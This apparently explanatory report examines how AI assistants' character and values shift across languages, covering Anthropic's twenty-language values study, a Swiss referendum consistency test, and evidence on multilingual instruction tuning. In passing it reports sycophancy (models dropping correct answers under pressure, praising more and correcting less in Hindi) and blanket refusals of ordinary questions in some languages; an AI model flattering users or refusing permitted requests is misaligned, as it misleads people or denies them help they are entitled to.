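# Multilingual preference data and character training as ways to keep an AI assistant's character consistent across languages

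## How an assistant's character differs between English and other languages

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model (a program that generates text) that its developer has trained further to answer requests. Its character, which some researchers call its persona, is the stable manner, traits and values it shows by default. For example, one assistant tends to joke and encourage, while another tends to correct figures and warn of risks. Researchers also use "persona" for an identity that a prompt or dataset gives the person asking, such as a retired nurse in Lagos. This user persona is separate from the assistant's character.

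Developers shape an assistant's character mostly with English material, but people talk to assistants in dozens of languages. If an assistant responds to the same request more warmly, bluntly or cautiously in one language than in another, there is a character gap between the two. The two main ways to narrow this gap are to add training examples and human preference data in other languages, and to do character training in more than one language.

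### How an assistant gets its character

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model, much of it from the web, and adjusts the model until it predicts well how a text continues. The resulting predictor can continue a text in the manner of almost any writer, from a forum poster to a physician, but has no settled manner of its own. Post-training is everything that turns this predictor into an assistant.

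Post-training usually starts with instruction tuning. The developer collects pairs of a request and a good response and trains the model to produce such responses. The aim is mainly to teach skills, but the assistant also picks up the manner of the people who wrote the responses. If they were courteous and often used bullet points, the assistant will be courteous and often use them too.

The next stage is training on preferences. The model produces two responses to a prompt, and a person or another model marks the better one. The prompt, responses and mark form a preference pair. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer uses many such pairs to train a reward model, which learns to score any response, and then trains the assistant towards responses that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on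 the pairs, making the preferred responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely. This stage also shapes the assistant's character, often unintentionally. For example, an annotator who keeps picking the more encouraging of two correct answers trains the assistant to be encouraging.

Character training explicitly targets an assistant's traits and values. A developer may start from a constitution, a written description of the character or principles it wants the assistant to have. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, has published *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behavior it intends Claude to have. The company treats this document as the final authority on the matter, and all its other guidance and training should agree with it. Anthropic also concedes in the document that training is difficult and that Claude's behavior might not always match the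 description.

English is the best-represented language at each of these stages. It has the largest share of the public web, and so of the text available for pretraining. Most ready-made collections of requests and responses are also in English. Baluta (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*, describes human feedback as coming predominantly from English-speaking annotators, but gives no figures for any particular model. Claude's constitution is written in English. The imbalance is greatest for low-resource languages, which have little text available for training, and the stages after pretraining may include almost no data in them.

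Such an assistant has a recognizable character in Dutch or Hindi mostly because of cross-lingual transfer, in which a change that the model learns from data in one language also appears in others. A model that learned to admit its mistakes from English examples will often admit them in Dutch. How completely a trait transfers has to be measured, and where it transfers badly, the model presumably follows habits it learned from its pretraining text in that language.

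Developers can add material in other languages by translating English examples, by hand or by machine, but translated text tends to contain translationese, traces of the source language that make it read unnaturally. Alternatively, they can collect native data, which consists of prompts, responses or judgments that speakers produce in their own language without translation.

Most research on multilingual preference data measures the quality of an assistant's responses, not its character. The usual measure is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's response to another's. The judge can be a person or an LLM judge, a language model that compares or scores responses. A high win rate in Hindi shows that Hindi speakers are getting good answers, but not whether the assistant is as cautious in Hindi as in English. A developer could therefore close the gap in quality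 between the two languages without narrowing the gap in character.

### Anthropic's measurement in twenty languages

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published on 13 July 2026, measured character directly and on a large scale by examining which values Claude expressed in 309,815 real conversations on Claude.ai. It built on *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), which extracted 3,307 distinct values from Claude's responses, drawing on 700,000 conversations from one week of February 2025. The earlier study counted as a value any normative consideration that a response states or demonstrates. Anthropic uses "values" to mean "values reflected by Claude’s behaviour and outputs", as quoted in The Week's *Why AI behaves differently in different languages*, and makes no claim about what goes on inside the model.

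Because a list of 3,307 values is too long for useful comparisons, the researchers grouped values with similar meanings by hand, leaving 339. They then sampled only conversations in which the user had given Claude a subjective task, such as advice on a job offer, because answers to purely factual questions reveal little about values. The sample covers two weeks in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. It is split equally among three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, with roughly 5,000 conversations for each combination of model and language.

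For each conversation, Claude marked each of the 339 values as present or absent, working inside a tool that keeps the text from human readers. The same tool recorded the task, the topic and the values the user had expressed. The researchers then applied dimensionality reduction, a statistical technique that condenses labels that tend to occur together into a few axes. Responses labeled "warm", for instance, are often also labeled "encouraging" and "positive", and less often "rigorous" or "accurate". A conversation's position on a single axis from warmth to rigor therefore captures much of this information. The closer a conversation is to the warm end, the more its warm values outweigh its rigorous ones.

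Four axes came out of this. The table gives typical values at the two ends of each, with the languages that Anthropic singles out.

| Axis | Typical values at each end | Languages leaning furthest |
|---|---|---|
| Deference vs. Caution | accommodation, respect for preferences / responsible guidance, harm reduction | Arabic to deference, English to caution |
| Warmth vs. Rigor | positive framing, encouragement / accuracy, transparency | Hindi and Arabic to warmth, English and Russian to rigor |
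| Depth vs. Brevity | nuance, critical thinking / brevity, compliance | English to depth, Arabic to brevity |
| Candor vs. Execution | honesty, intellectual humility / results orientation, optimization | Dutch to candor, Indonesian to execution |

Claude's character differs most between languages on the Warmth vs. Rigor and Candor vs. Execution axes. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude shows warmth through polite language, humor, playfulness and affirmation of the person's ideas and work. In English and Russian, it more often challenges assumptions, corrects details and asks for evidence. In Dutch, it stands out for admitting its errors. English and Arabic fall on opposite sides of all four axes, with English on the side of caution, rigor, depth and candor.

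Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and may come away with different impressions of how good it is because Claude framed the assessment with different values. The actual data come from whatever users happened to ask, not from the same request submitted in twenty languages. A character gap is a difference that remains when the request is the same, and the researchers could only approximate that condition by controlling statistically for task, topic and the user's own values. Without such controls the result would mean little, since Hindi speakers might simply bring Claude more personal troubles and Russian speakers more code. Some confounding could remain even with the controls, because Claude tends to mirror the user's tone, and 339 yes-or-no labels may miss part of that tone.

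Anthropic expresses positions on the axes in standard deviations, which measure how widely conversations scatter around their average. The largest value between models is 0.24, for Opus 4.7 towards caution. Sonnet 4.6 lies 0.14 towards deference on the same axis, so the two are 0.38 apart. If conversations followed a bell curve, a random one from Opus 4.7 would be more cautious than a random one from Sonnet 4.6 about 61 times in 100, compared with 50 if the models didn't differ. A user would hardly notice this in one exchange, but over many conversations it adds up to a reputation. The models' positions match their reputations: people describe Sonnet 4.6 as warm, and Claude.ai users have remarked that Opus 4.7 hedges more than other models. Anthropic takes this match as a sign that the method measures something real, but The Decoder points out that some of those descriptions are the company's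 own, so they are not an independent check.

The four axes together capture 15% of the variation in Claude's values that remains after the controls, so a language could change Claude's character in ways the axes do not measure. The two ends of an axis are also not always opposites. More deference tended to go with less caution, and more warmth with less rigor, but depth and brevity could appear in the same conversation, and so could candor and execution. A lean towards execution in Indonesian therefore need not mean that Claude is less honest there.

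A more serious doubt is that the labels themselves may be biased by language. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study, assigned them, and it might label Arabic courtesy formulas as warmth where a native speaker would see only ordinary manners. Arabic would then be rated as warm regardless of how Claude had behaved. Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and tested whether they changed when 800 conversations were translated into eight languages, but it does not rule out that some language-dependent bias remains. The ranking is probably right at the extremes, with Hindi and Arabic warmer than English and Russian, because the accompanying descriptions of behavior are so consistent. Small differences between languages ranked close together are less reliable.

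### Two suggested causes

Anthropic offers two explanations, both involving training data, and has confirmed neither. The first is that some languages have far more data than others, and training Claude to express consistent values may work better in languages with more data. The second is that the text available in one language may contain a larger share of professional writing than the text in another, and professional writing reflects particular values.

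The two explanations would call for different fixes. If the problem is the quantity of data, adding more ordinary post-training data in Hindi or Arabic should bring Claude's character in those languages closer to the intended one. If the problem is the composition of the data, the developer has to consider what kind of text it adds, because a lot of text in the wrong genre could make matters worse. The explanations also predict different patterns. If quantity is the cause, languages with less data should drift further from the intended character, whereas if composition is the cause, two languages with equally plentiful data could still differ a good deal.

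English lies at the far end of three axes, which loosely fits the data-quantity explanation. If Anthropic has trained Claude towards caution, rigor and depth, that training would have worked best in the language with the most data. Other explanations also fit. Claude may be following the conversational norms of each language, in which case some of the variation might be welcome rather than a fault of the training. The differences could also come from pretraining or any later stage. Anthropic lists tracing them to particular data and stages as future work. Its constitution describes core values such as warmth, caution and honesty but doesn't specify how they should vary between languages.

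### Other models and other measures

Whether an assistant counts as consistent across languages depends a good deal on the assistant and on what is measured. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) tested nine leading models on Swiss referenda. For every federal vote, the Swiss government issues a booklet in German, French, Italian and Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. Barmettler gave the models the official texts for 48 votes held between March 2021 and March 2026, in all four languages, and had them answer only yes or no. Because the texts are official in every language, a clumsy translation is much less likely to have changed the question.

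The main comparison used the short summary from each booklet. The table shows the share of votes on which each model gave the same answer in every language, excluding refusals, and how often it voted yes in each language. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is missing because it refused 98% of the short German questions.

| Model | Same answer in all languages | Yes, German | Yes, French | Yes, Italian | Yes, Romansh |
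|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.8% | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 83.3% | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.3% | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.2% | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% |
| Command A | 77.1% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3% | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% |
| Mistral Large | 50.0% | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% |

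Mistral's model approves 17% of proposals in German and 82% in Romansh. The Romansh figure is unreliable because the model refused 42% of those questions, leaving about 28 answers, but counting refusals as no would still give about 48% approval. Meta's Llama stands out in Italian, where it approves 94% of proposals. These are the only two models for which Barmettler found statistically significant effects of language. The shifts do not match the divide between German-speaking and French-speaking Swiss voters, so there is no sign that the models are adapting to the politics of each language community, though with 48 votes the test could easily have missed a moderate correlation. Barmettler attributes the differences to how the models process the languages.

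Grok's consistency score of 83.3% is less impressive than Qwen's identical score, because Grok votes no so often that its answers in the four languages would match on about 61% of the votes even if they were unrelated. The equivalent figure for GPT-5.4 is only about 13%. But GPT-5.4 also matched the actual referendum result on 97.9% of the votes, and a model that has memorized results from its training data would give the same answer in any language. Barmettler argues that this problem does not affect the language comparison, because memorization would make answers consistent and those of Mistral and Llama are not. That argument covers the inconsistent models but does not explain why GPT-5.4 is consistent. As a partial check, Barmettler compared votes before and after each model's release for the six models with known release dates. The comparison found no significant drop in how well the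 models matched the results, but it included few later votes.

Claude Opus 4.6 was included in both the Swiss ballot study and Anthropic's sample. It gave the same verdict in all four languages on 93.8% of the ballots, while Anthropic found that the values Claude expresses shift with the language. These results are compatible because a yes-or-no verdict can't convey warmth or hedging, and the four languages don't include Hindi or Arabic. An assistant may well keep the same positions across languages while its manner changes.

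Positions on more sensitive questions can also shift between languages. *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?*, a forum post, reports an experiment in which two OpenAI models and two Claude models scored topics from 0 to 100 for how important and positive they are for society, 20 times in each language. Under Arabic prompts, scores were generally lower for homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion, and higher for Islam, Christianity and religion in general. Scores for gender equality, democracy and free speech were comparatively stable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused all 20 times in Hindi but did nothing similar in the other languages. The test covered few topics and only four languages, and the author warns against concluding that the models have a coherent set of values for each language.

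A writer for the magazine The Argument came to nearly the opposite view, concluding that the Sapir-Whorf hypothesis, the idea that the language people speak shapes how they think, is probably false for AI systems. The writer paid human translators to put value questions into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, then posed them to ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Some questions came from a survey and others were written as a person asking for advice, so this test differs from the previous one in wording as well as in models. The writer asked everything three times and found that answers could vary substantially within a single model and a single language. In any small comparison, then, a difference between two languages is meaningful only if it exceeds the chance variation in the same model's answers within one language.

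Personality ratings show smaller differences, at least between English and Japanese. Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026), in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, had GPT-5.2 play both speakers in 1,080 ten-turn dialogues in each language. They varied one speaker's personality and style, and an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated that speaker on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). On a five-point scale, the typical difference between the languages ranged from 0.30 for agreeableness to 0.50 for neuroticism.

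Those numbers are small compared with the uncertainty in the ratings. When the researchers had a second model, OpenAI's o3-mini, rate the English dialogues again, the two models' ratings differed by 0.44 on openness, 0.53 on conscientiousness and 0.57 on extraversion, all larger than the differences between English and Japanese. Only for neuroticism was the gap between languages (0.50) clearly larger than the gap between judges (0.28). Much of that language gap may come from a few situations. When told to be emotionally expressive in a casual chat, GPT-5.2 came across as markedly less stable in English, but the effect was weaker in Japanese. When told to be a neurotic but rational salesperson, it stayed calmer in Japanese than in English.

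The study is also limited as evidence about default character because the prompt explicitly assigns a trait in 45 of its 54 conditions, each of which combines a personality, a role and a style. Only one condition, a chat partner with no specified trait or style, comes close to showing how an assistant behaves without such instructions, and it has 20 dialogues per language. An explicit instruction to be extraverted may well hide any difference that exists without it. The finding is therefore better evidence that GPT-5.2 follows personality instructions similarly in two languages than that it has the same character in both.

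Baluta ran a much smaller study of undirected behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 12 prompts three times each in English, French, Romanian, Spanish, Italian and German, for a total of 216 responses. It had no system prompt (standing instructions a developer can place before a conversation). Baluta, who spent 12 years assessing language proficiency for the US government's language school, translated the prompts and judged the answers alone.

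French responses averaged 266 words, about 30% more than the German average of 205. This is weak evidence of a difference in character, because German uses one compound word where French uses three or four, so the same content can produce different word counts. The answers to an ambiguous prompt are better evidence. The user writes that "they" said it would be better if "we" didn't come, and asks what to do. In German, Claude asked for clarification in all three runs before offering any guidance. In English it also flagged the ambiguity, but in a warmer tone and with an offer to help. In French it acknowledged the emotional side of the situation and then gave reflective advice, and in Italian and Romanian it gave practical advice. Baluta describes the Spanish answers inconsistently, writing in the results that they resolved the ambiguity silently and in the discussion that they offered several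 interpretations and asked for more context. The test used one prompt, three runs and one assessor, so there is no second assessment to show which description is correct.

Baluta links these patterns to the discourse norms of each language. The link is plausible, but it is easy to make for an expert who knows the norms and can see which language a response is in. Other observations depend less on interpretation. When the prompt called for emotional support, only the German answers included the phone number of a particular crisis line. When it asked how to honor an elderly relative who had died, the Romanian answers mentioned none of the Orthodox customs a Romanian would expect, such as the *parastas* (a memorial service) or *coliva* (the boiled wheat dish that goes with it). Baluta thought they read like competent translations of an English template. Claude was, if anything, too consistent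 on this prompt, and a developer who measured only how much the answers differed from the English ones would have counted the Romanian answers as a success.

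## Deciding which differences between languages to remove

Before collecting data in Hindi or Romanian, a developer has to decide what the assistant's character should be in that language. An annotator comparing two Romanian answers about honoring a dead relative can't mark the better one without knowing whether it should resemble the English answer or mention the *parastas*, an Orthodox memorial service. Anthropic hasn't settled this for Claude, because it is unsure how much of the variation it measured between languages is desirable.

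### Competence, manner and substance

An assistant's answers can differ between languages in competence, manner or substance. Competence is how well the assistant writes and reasons, and its answers are clumsy or thin where it is weak. Manner covers politeness, directness, humor and the order of praise and criticism. Substance is what the user learns from the answer, such as how good the user's work is, what risks it has and how sure the assistant is.

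Suppose three people ask an assistant for feedback on the same weak business plan, one in English, one in Hindi and one in Japanese. Each wants to quit a job and deliver lunches to offices by subscription. The plan needs 400 subscribers to break even, has no budget for finding them and relies on four months of savings. In English, the assistant warns at once that the savings will probably run out before there are enough customers. The Japanese reply differs in manner. It thanks the user for sharing the plan and wonders where the 400 subscribers would come from before giving the same warning.

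The Hindi answer could go wrong in two ways. One is a failure of competence, in which the assistant misses the problem with the savings and offers general advice about knowing the market in stiff, bookish sentences. The other is a difference in substance, in which it writes fluent Hindi, praises the idea and suggests a marketing budget as a possible improvement, but leaves out the warning. A developer can tell the two apart by asking the model in Hindi when the savings will run out. If it answers correctly, it was able to give the warning but left it out.

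Models are often less competent in some languages than in others. For *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) wrote 20 requests for advice on subjects such as health, business and education, with no cultural details. They put these to five small and mid-sized models in six languages, and an LLM judge scored the answers. Answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew scored consistently lower than those in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. A judge biased against Hindi text could produce the same result, so Jain and Chopra translated some answers between Hindi and English. English answers translated into Hindi still scored higher than Hindi answers translated into English, which suggests that the weakness was in the content.

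Nobody argues for keeping such differences, but they can be mistaken for differences in character. An assistant that challenges few assumptions in Hindi may be holding back out of warmth, or it may have failed to notice them. A developer also can't assume that improving a model's accuracy in a language will improve its candor. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) measures sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy, as the share of correct answers that a model abandons under pressure. The Qwen model in the study was least accurate in Japanese but also gave way least often there. It gave way most often in English, and on one benchmark its rates varied by more than 50 points across languages.

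### The case for one character everywhere

The simplest argument for uniformity is that speakers of every language should get equally good service. If an assistant warns an English speaker but encourages a Hindi speaker in the same situation, the Hindi speaker gets worse advice, even if the conversation is more pleasant. Uniformity also makes an assistant predictable. A bank that tests an assistant in English and offers it to customers in five languages needs the test results to hold in all five, and a bilingual user shouldn't get a different verdict by switching languages.

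A single specification also lets the developer check the assistant's behavior in every language against the same standard. If each language has its own standard, a developer can excuse almost any failing in Hindi as respect for Hindi norms. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic acknowledges that clear rules are more transparent than case-by-case judgment and make violations easier to identify, although it generally prefers judgment because rules can't anticipate every situation.

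For current models, that excuse would often be wrong. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, compared one model's civic and moral judgments in several languages with people's answers to the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. The model's judgments varied with the language, but the variation did not preserve the moral diversity between countries. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), which examines how seven models respond to users' factual errors, reports a more specific mismatch. Five of the seven gave the most praise in Hindi, although earlier research describes praise as more conditional and constrained in South and East Asian cultures. Four of them also corrected errors explicitly less often in Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba than in English, which fits the indirect style that researchers associate with those languages.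 Some of the variation may be adaptation, but a developer has to check each case against how speakers behave.

Answers that match across languages can also all be wrong. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) argues that a model's stance on a subjective cultural topic should not change with the language if the user persona stays the same. But it separates this consistency from accuracy, since a model that invents the same false answer in two languages is consistent, and training towards a consensus answer doesn't guarantee that the consensus is right. A developer can't simply make the other languages match English either, because English is where the Qwen model gives way most easily.

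### The case for adapting to each language

The opposing argument starts with how people differ between countries, since they don't show the same traits to the same degree everywhere. In *Can LLMs Express Personality Across Cultures?*, Dey, Khanter and colleagues (2025) compared six countries using a large collection of Big Five questionnaires. They measured how far, on average, one country's scores would have to move to match the distribution of another's. Between the United States and Brazil, the distance was 0.31 for openness and 0.85 for conscientiousness, with traits typically rated from 1 to 5. Between India and Saudi Arabia, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.57. Dey and colleagues also cite research that found lower average extraversion in East Asia, and they note that people in Japan may find assertiveness disruptive where Americans would accept it.

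These figures are a weak basis for designing an assistant. The collection has 212,625 Americans but only 398 people from Japan and 98 from Saudi Arabia. More importantly, the questionnaires record how people describe themselves, and a reserved person may well want a blunt adviser. The Community Alignment dataset is more relevant because it records people's choices between responses, and these preferences also differ by country.

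Advocates of adaptation also suspect that a supposedly neutral character is really an English-speaking one. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) observes that specific groups write constitutions, so the resulting models may reflect those groups' cultural perspectives. Evaluation can have the same bias. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that gives women in India information about sexual and reproductive health. Under the rubrics of HealthBench, a benchmark for medical answers, the chatbot lost marks for dietary advice suited to India because the advice didn't match a list of fish sold in the United States.

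People who share a language can belong to different cultures. Bui and colleagues point out that a medical question in Spanish could come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. Yet models tend to treat language as a sign of culture. Jain and Chopra translated all their non-English answers into English and had an LLM judge assign each to one of six cultures. The judge mostly chose the culture associated with the original language, although the questions contained no cultural details. The judge had no neutral option, so the test may overstate how culturally marked the answers were. Still, it points to a real risk that a Hindi speaker in London asking about the lunch business could get advice on Indian food licenses.

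Adaptation can also become stereotyping. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compares models' choices with people's and finds that models apply some national norms too strictly. The models chose norms of social connection where people favored procedural fairness, and they upheld customs of symbolic gift-giving more than people did.

Even an accurate adaptation gives all speakers of a language the same version of the assistant, and models' answers are already more alike than people's. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) gave 23 open-weight models 30 open-ended prompts in each of 13 languages and had each model answer every prompt 50 times. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, pairs of answers from the same model averaged 0.857, pairs from different models 0.750 and pairs from different people 0.657. Answers from different models were more alike than answers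 from different people in every language except Basque.

Models that were better at a language also gave less varied answers in it, so closing gaps in competence could make answers more uniform within each language. The study can't show whether a model gives English and Japanese speakers the same answer, because the prompts differed between languages, and it didn't include Hindi. It is relevant to the target because an assistant can have a stable character without giving stock answers. For example, it can be equally candid with everyone about the lunch business and still suggest different ways to rescue it.

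### When softening a criticism changes the conclusion

An obvious compromise, and close to the one OpenAI has adopted, is to keep values the same across languages and let manner vary. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, forbids localization from overriding any principle above the "guideline" level, except to comply with the law. The company's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) adds that localization may affect language or tone but can't change the substance or balance of facts. The Japanese answer about the lunch business meets this standard easily because its polite opening leaves the warning intact. The compromise is harder to apply when the wording itself expresses the assessment.

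Phrases that express confidence are a good test case for deciding which differences to remove. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had GPT-4o and two Llama models answer 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages and include a phrase such as "I think" or "I am 100% sure". In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's phrases were weak, whereas in English 96% were moderate or strong. This matches human speakers, who also hedge more in Japanese.

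The researchers then recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese, and tested them in that language and in English. Participants saw a hard geography question and the beginning of an answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on answers more in Japanese than in English, however much confidence the answers expressed, even when they were hedged. The extra hedging in Japanese therefore protected readers less than its frequency suggests.

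Rathi and colleagues also calculate the risk of relying on wrong answers. People relied on strongly worded answers 79% of the time in Japanese and 66% in English, and about 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded Japanese answers were wrong, compared with 11% in English. Multiplying the rates gives a risk of 11.7% in Japanese and 7.5% in English. These figures apply only to strongly worded answers, which are rarer in Japanese, so they don't establish that Japanese readers rely on wrong answers more often overall. The discounting of hedges matters more here. If a developer translates a hedge word for word, a Japanese reader may take away less doubt than an English reader, so conveying the same doubt may require a stronger hedge.

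Indirect criticism can have opposite effects in different languages. A Japanese reader may understand "that would be a little difficult" as a plain no, while an English reader may take it as encouragement to try harder. An assistant can keep the same values while varying its manner between languages, but only if readers in both languages reach the same conclusion. Comparing translations of the two answers won't show whether readers do.

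The constitution's standard of honesty also covers what the reader is led to believe. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to tell even white lies, or to create false impressions through framing or selective emphasis. Claude can still be tactful. When someone asks whether they could have saved a pet that died of a preventable illness, it can point out that hindsight makes things clearer than they were at the time, without claiming that nothing could have been done. Claude should be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic". A Hindi answer therefore fails this standard if it leaves the user believing the lunch plan is sound, even if its warmth suits Hindi conversation.

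Some evidence suggests that models fail in this direction. *Extending Beacon to Hindi* (2026) reports that four small models were 12 to 16 percentage points more sycophantic in Hindi than in English. However, it used only 50 prompts per model and attributes the increase mainly to cultural adaptation, so the language alone may have little effect.

### What professionals choose

Bui and colleagues asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States to choose between consistency and adaptation. Of these, 170 worked in medicine, 121 in natural language processing (NLP) and 57 in anthropology. Under the consistency option, medical answers should rest on current science and language should not influence them. Under the adaptation option, answers should reflect the medical approaches that prevail in the language's culture. The researchers also gave the survey to 11 open-weight models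 and told them to answer as a member of one of these professions from one of the three countries.

| Profession | People choosing consistency | Models in that role choosing consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropology | 19% | 16% |
| Medicine | 54% | 84% |
| NLP | 61% | 80% |

Anthropologists clearly favored adaptation in all three countries, while the other two professions were divided. Among medical professionals, 65% chose consistency in Germany, 53% in Spain and 43% in the United States. Only the German group differed significantly from an even split. The models did not reproduce this variation between countries and greatly overstated support for consistency in medicine and NLP, so a developer can't use simulated respondents to find out what people want.

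The survey does not support a simple rule for an assistant's character. It covered only medical answers, included no patients, and offered two main positions, each of which combined what an answer says with how it says it. People who wanted the same medical facts in a locally suitable tone could only choose "other", and the researchers assigned those responses to one of the two positions where they could. Bui and colleagues also say that no one has tested whether consistency or adaptation leads to better outcomes for users.

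Some medical content should differ by country rather than by language. The American guideline uses a tool with about ten variables alongside bone density to identify people at high risk of fractures from osteoporosis, whereas German-speaking countries use one with more than 50. A German speaker living in Texas presumably needs advice that fits the American guideline.

### A usable target

A target is usable if an annotator can apply it to two actual responses. "Be warm but honest in every language" is too vague, because the dispute is about how much warmth is compatible with honesty. For the lunch business, a more precise target might look like this:

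| Aspect of the answer | May it vary? | Application to the lunch business |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and serious risks | No | Every user learns that the savings will probably run out |
| Confidence that the reader takes away | No | The wording changes wherever the same doubt needs a different phrase |
| Response to pushback | No | The verdict changes for new information, not for insistence |
| Politeness, directness, humor, order of praise and criticism | Yes, by language and user | The Japanese answer can open with thanks |
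| Laws, prices and customs | Yes, by the user's location | The assistant asks where the business will operate |

This division protects users most from the differences they are least able to correct themselves. Someone who finds the Japanese answer too polite can ask for a blunter one, but a user who never received the warning has no reason to ask for it. The row on confidence is the hardest to enforce, because the developer has to show answers to native speakers and ask what they would conclude about the plan.

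Developers currently make these decisions. OpenAI says it develops the *Model Spec* through a company-wide process that draws on what its teams hear from people around the world. It is also exploring localized systems with governments and has begun piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia. A government can reasonably say which curriculum or law applies, but it also has an interest in how candidly an assistant discusses politics. As a safeguard in products such as ChatGPT, OpenAI tells users in each response what type of information it has removed for legal reasons and why.

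Governments, however, are poor judges of politeness or humor. Anthropic accepts that deciding how Claude's values should vary would mean weighing the perspectives of each language's speakers. It would be sensible for the developer to set and publish the rules on substance, and for speakers to decide on manner. For a language such as Spanish or Arabic, those speakers would have to come from several countries. Where they disagree, the developer would still have to choose a default that users can change.

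## How far a small amount of multilingual instruction data goes

A developer who wants an assistant to give the same warning in Hindi as in English has to decide how many Hindi examples to train on. Research from 2023 and 2024 found that instruction tuning on a few dozen examples, spread over several languages, made a model follow instructions much better in all of those languages. Later studies confirm this for some models and tasks but find limits for others. All of these studies measure how well a model performs tasks, so they don't show whether so little data could also carry a character into another language.

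### The experiment with forty examples

The best-known version of the result comes from Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*. They started with PaLM 2-S, a Google model pretrained on hundreds of languages, and 4,640 English request-response pairs. The requests resemble what people ask chatbots, such as how to keep a dog hydrated. The researchers used Google Translate to translate every pair into 11 more languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Swahili.

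They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of multilingual data. For a share of P%, they divided P% of the examples evenly among the 12 languages and left the rest in English. Each example appeared once, in a single language. P ran from 10 to 100 in steps of ten, and one extra set had a P of 1. That set had only about 40 examples across the 11 non-English languages, or fewer than four for each.

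To score a model in Hindi, the researchers compared it with a reference model tuned only on the full Hindi set. Both models answered the same 617 requests, and a larger model, PaLM 2-L, picked the better answer to each. It judged every pair twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time. The model being scored earned 1 point if its answer won both times, 0.5 for a split decision and 0 if it lost both times. The model's score is its average points per request, as a percentage, so 50 means parity with the reference model.

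Most of the improvement outside English came from the first 40 non-English examples. Larger shares of non-English data lowered the English score because they displaced English examples. The model trained on an even mix of all 12 languages still matched or beat the reference models in eight of them, although it was trained on fewer than 400 examples per language and each reference model was trained on 4,640.

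When Shaham and colleagues trained on English and five other languages, scores also rose in six languages that had no training examples, even when the five made up only 1% of the training set. In another series of experiments, they kept the number of examples fixed and varied the number of languages from one to six. The average score in the left-out languages rose to close to 50 with four training languages, then leveled off.

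The judge was fairly reliable where the researchers checked it. In each of four languages, they had two native speakers compare answers to 50 requests. The judge agreed with the speakers 79.5% of the time in English, 77% in Spanish, 76.5% in Russian and 75% in Hebrew, while the speakers agreed with each other between 79% and 85% of the time. The researchers did not run this check for Hindi, Arabic or Swahili.

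A score of 50 in Hindi means only parity with a model tuned on machine-translated Hindi. The model may still do worse in Hindi than in English. The test requests were also translated. *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports that models tuned on native data do better on tests written natively, an advantage that a translated test might not show.

### Why so little data can be enough

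A common explanation is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that instruction tuning only steers it towards a suitable format for using them. A model pretrained on a lot of Russian text can probably already explain a theorem in Russian, but it lacks the habit of answering a Russian question rather than continuing the text with more questions. English examples teach most of that habit, and a few examples in other languages may be enough to teach the model to apply it in every language.

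Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich (2023), in *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, add that the model has to learn to reply in the language of the request. They worked mainly with Llama 2 7B, whose pretraining text was more than 90% English. Starting from 3,200 English conversations, they swapped in 200 Spanish ones, then 200 Russian ones, and so on up to five languages besides English. GPT-3.5 rated the helpfulness of the replies from 1 to 6, and any reply in the wrong language got a 1. Scores in languages well represented in pretraining jumped with the first added language and leveled off by the time the training set contained three languages.

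Part of that jump must come from replying in the right language, since the scoring heavily penalized replies in any other. This can't explain much of the improvement in PaLM 2, because when Shaham and colleagues checked 240 replies from models tuned in one language and tested in others, 239 were already in the language of the request. The additional examples in their experiment therefore seem to have improved the answers themselves.

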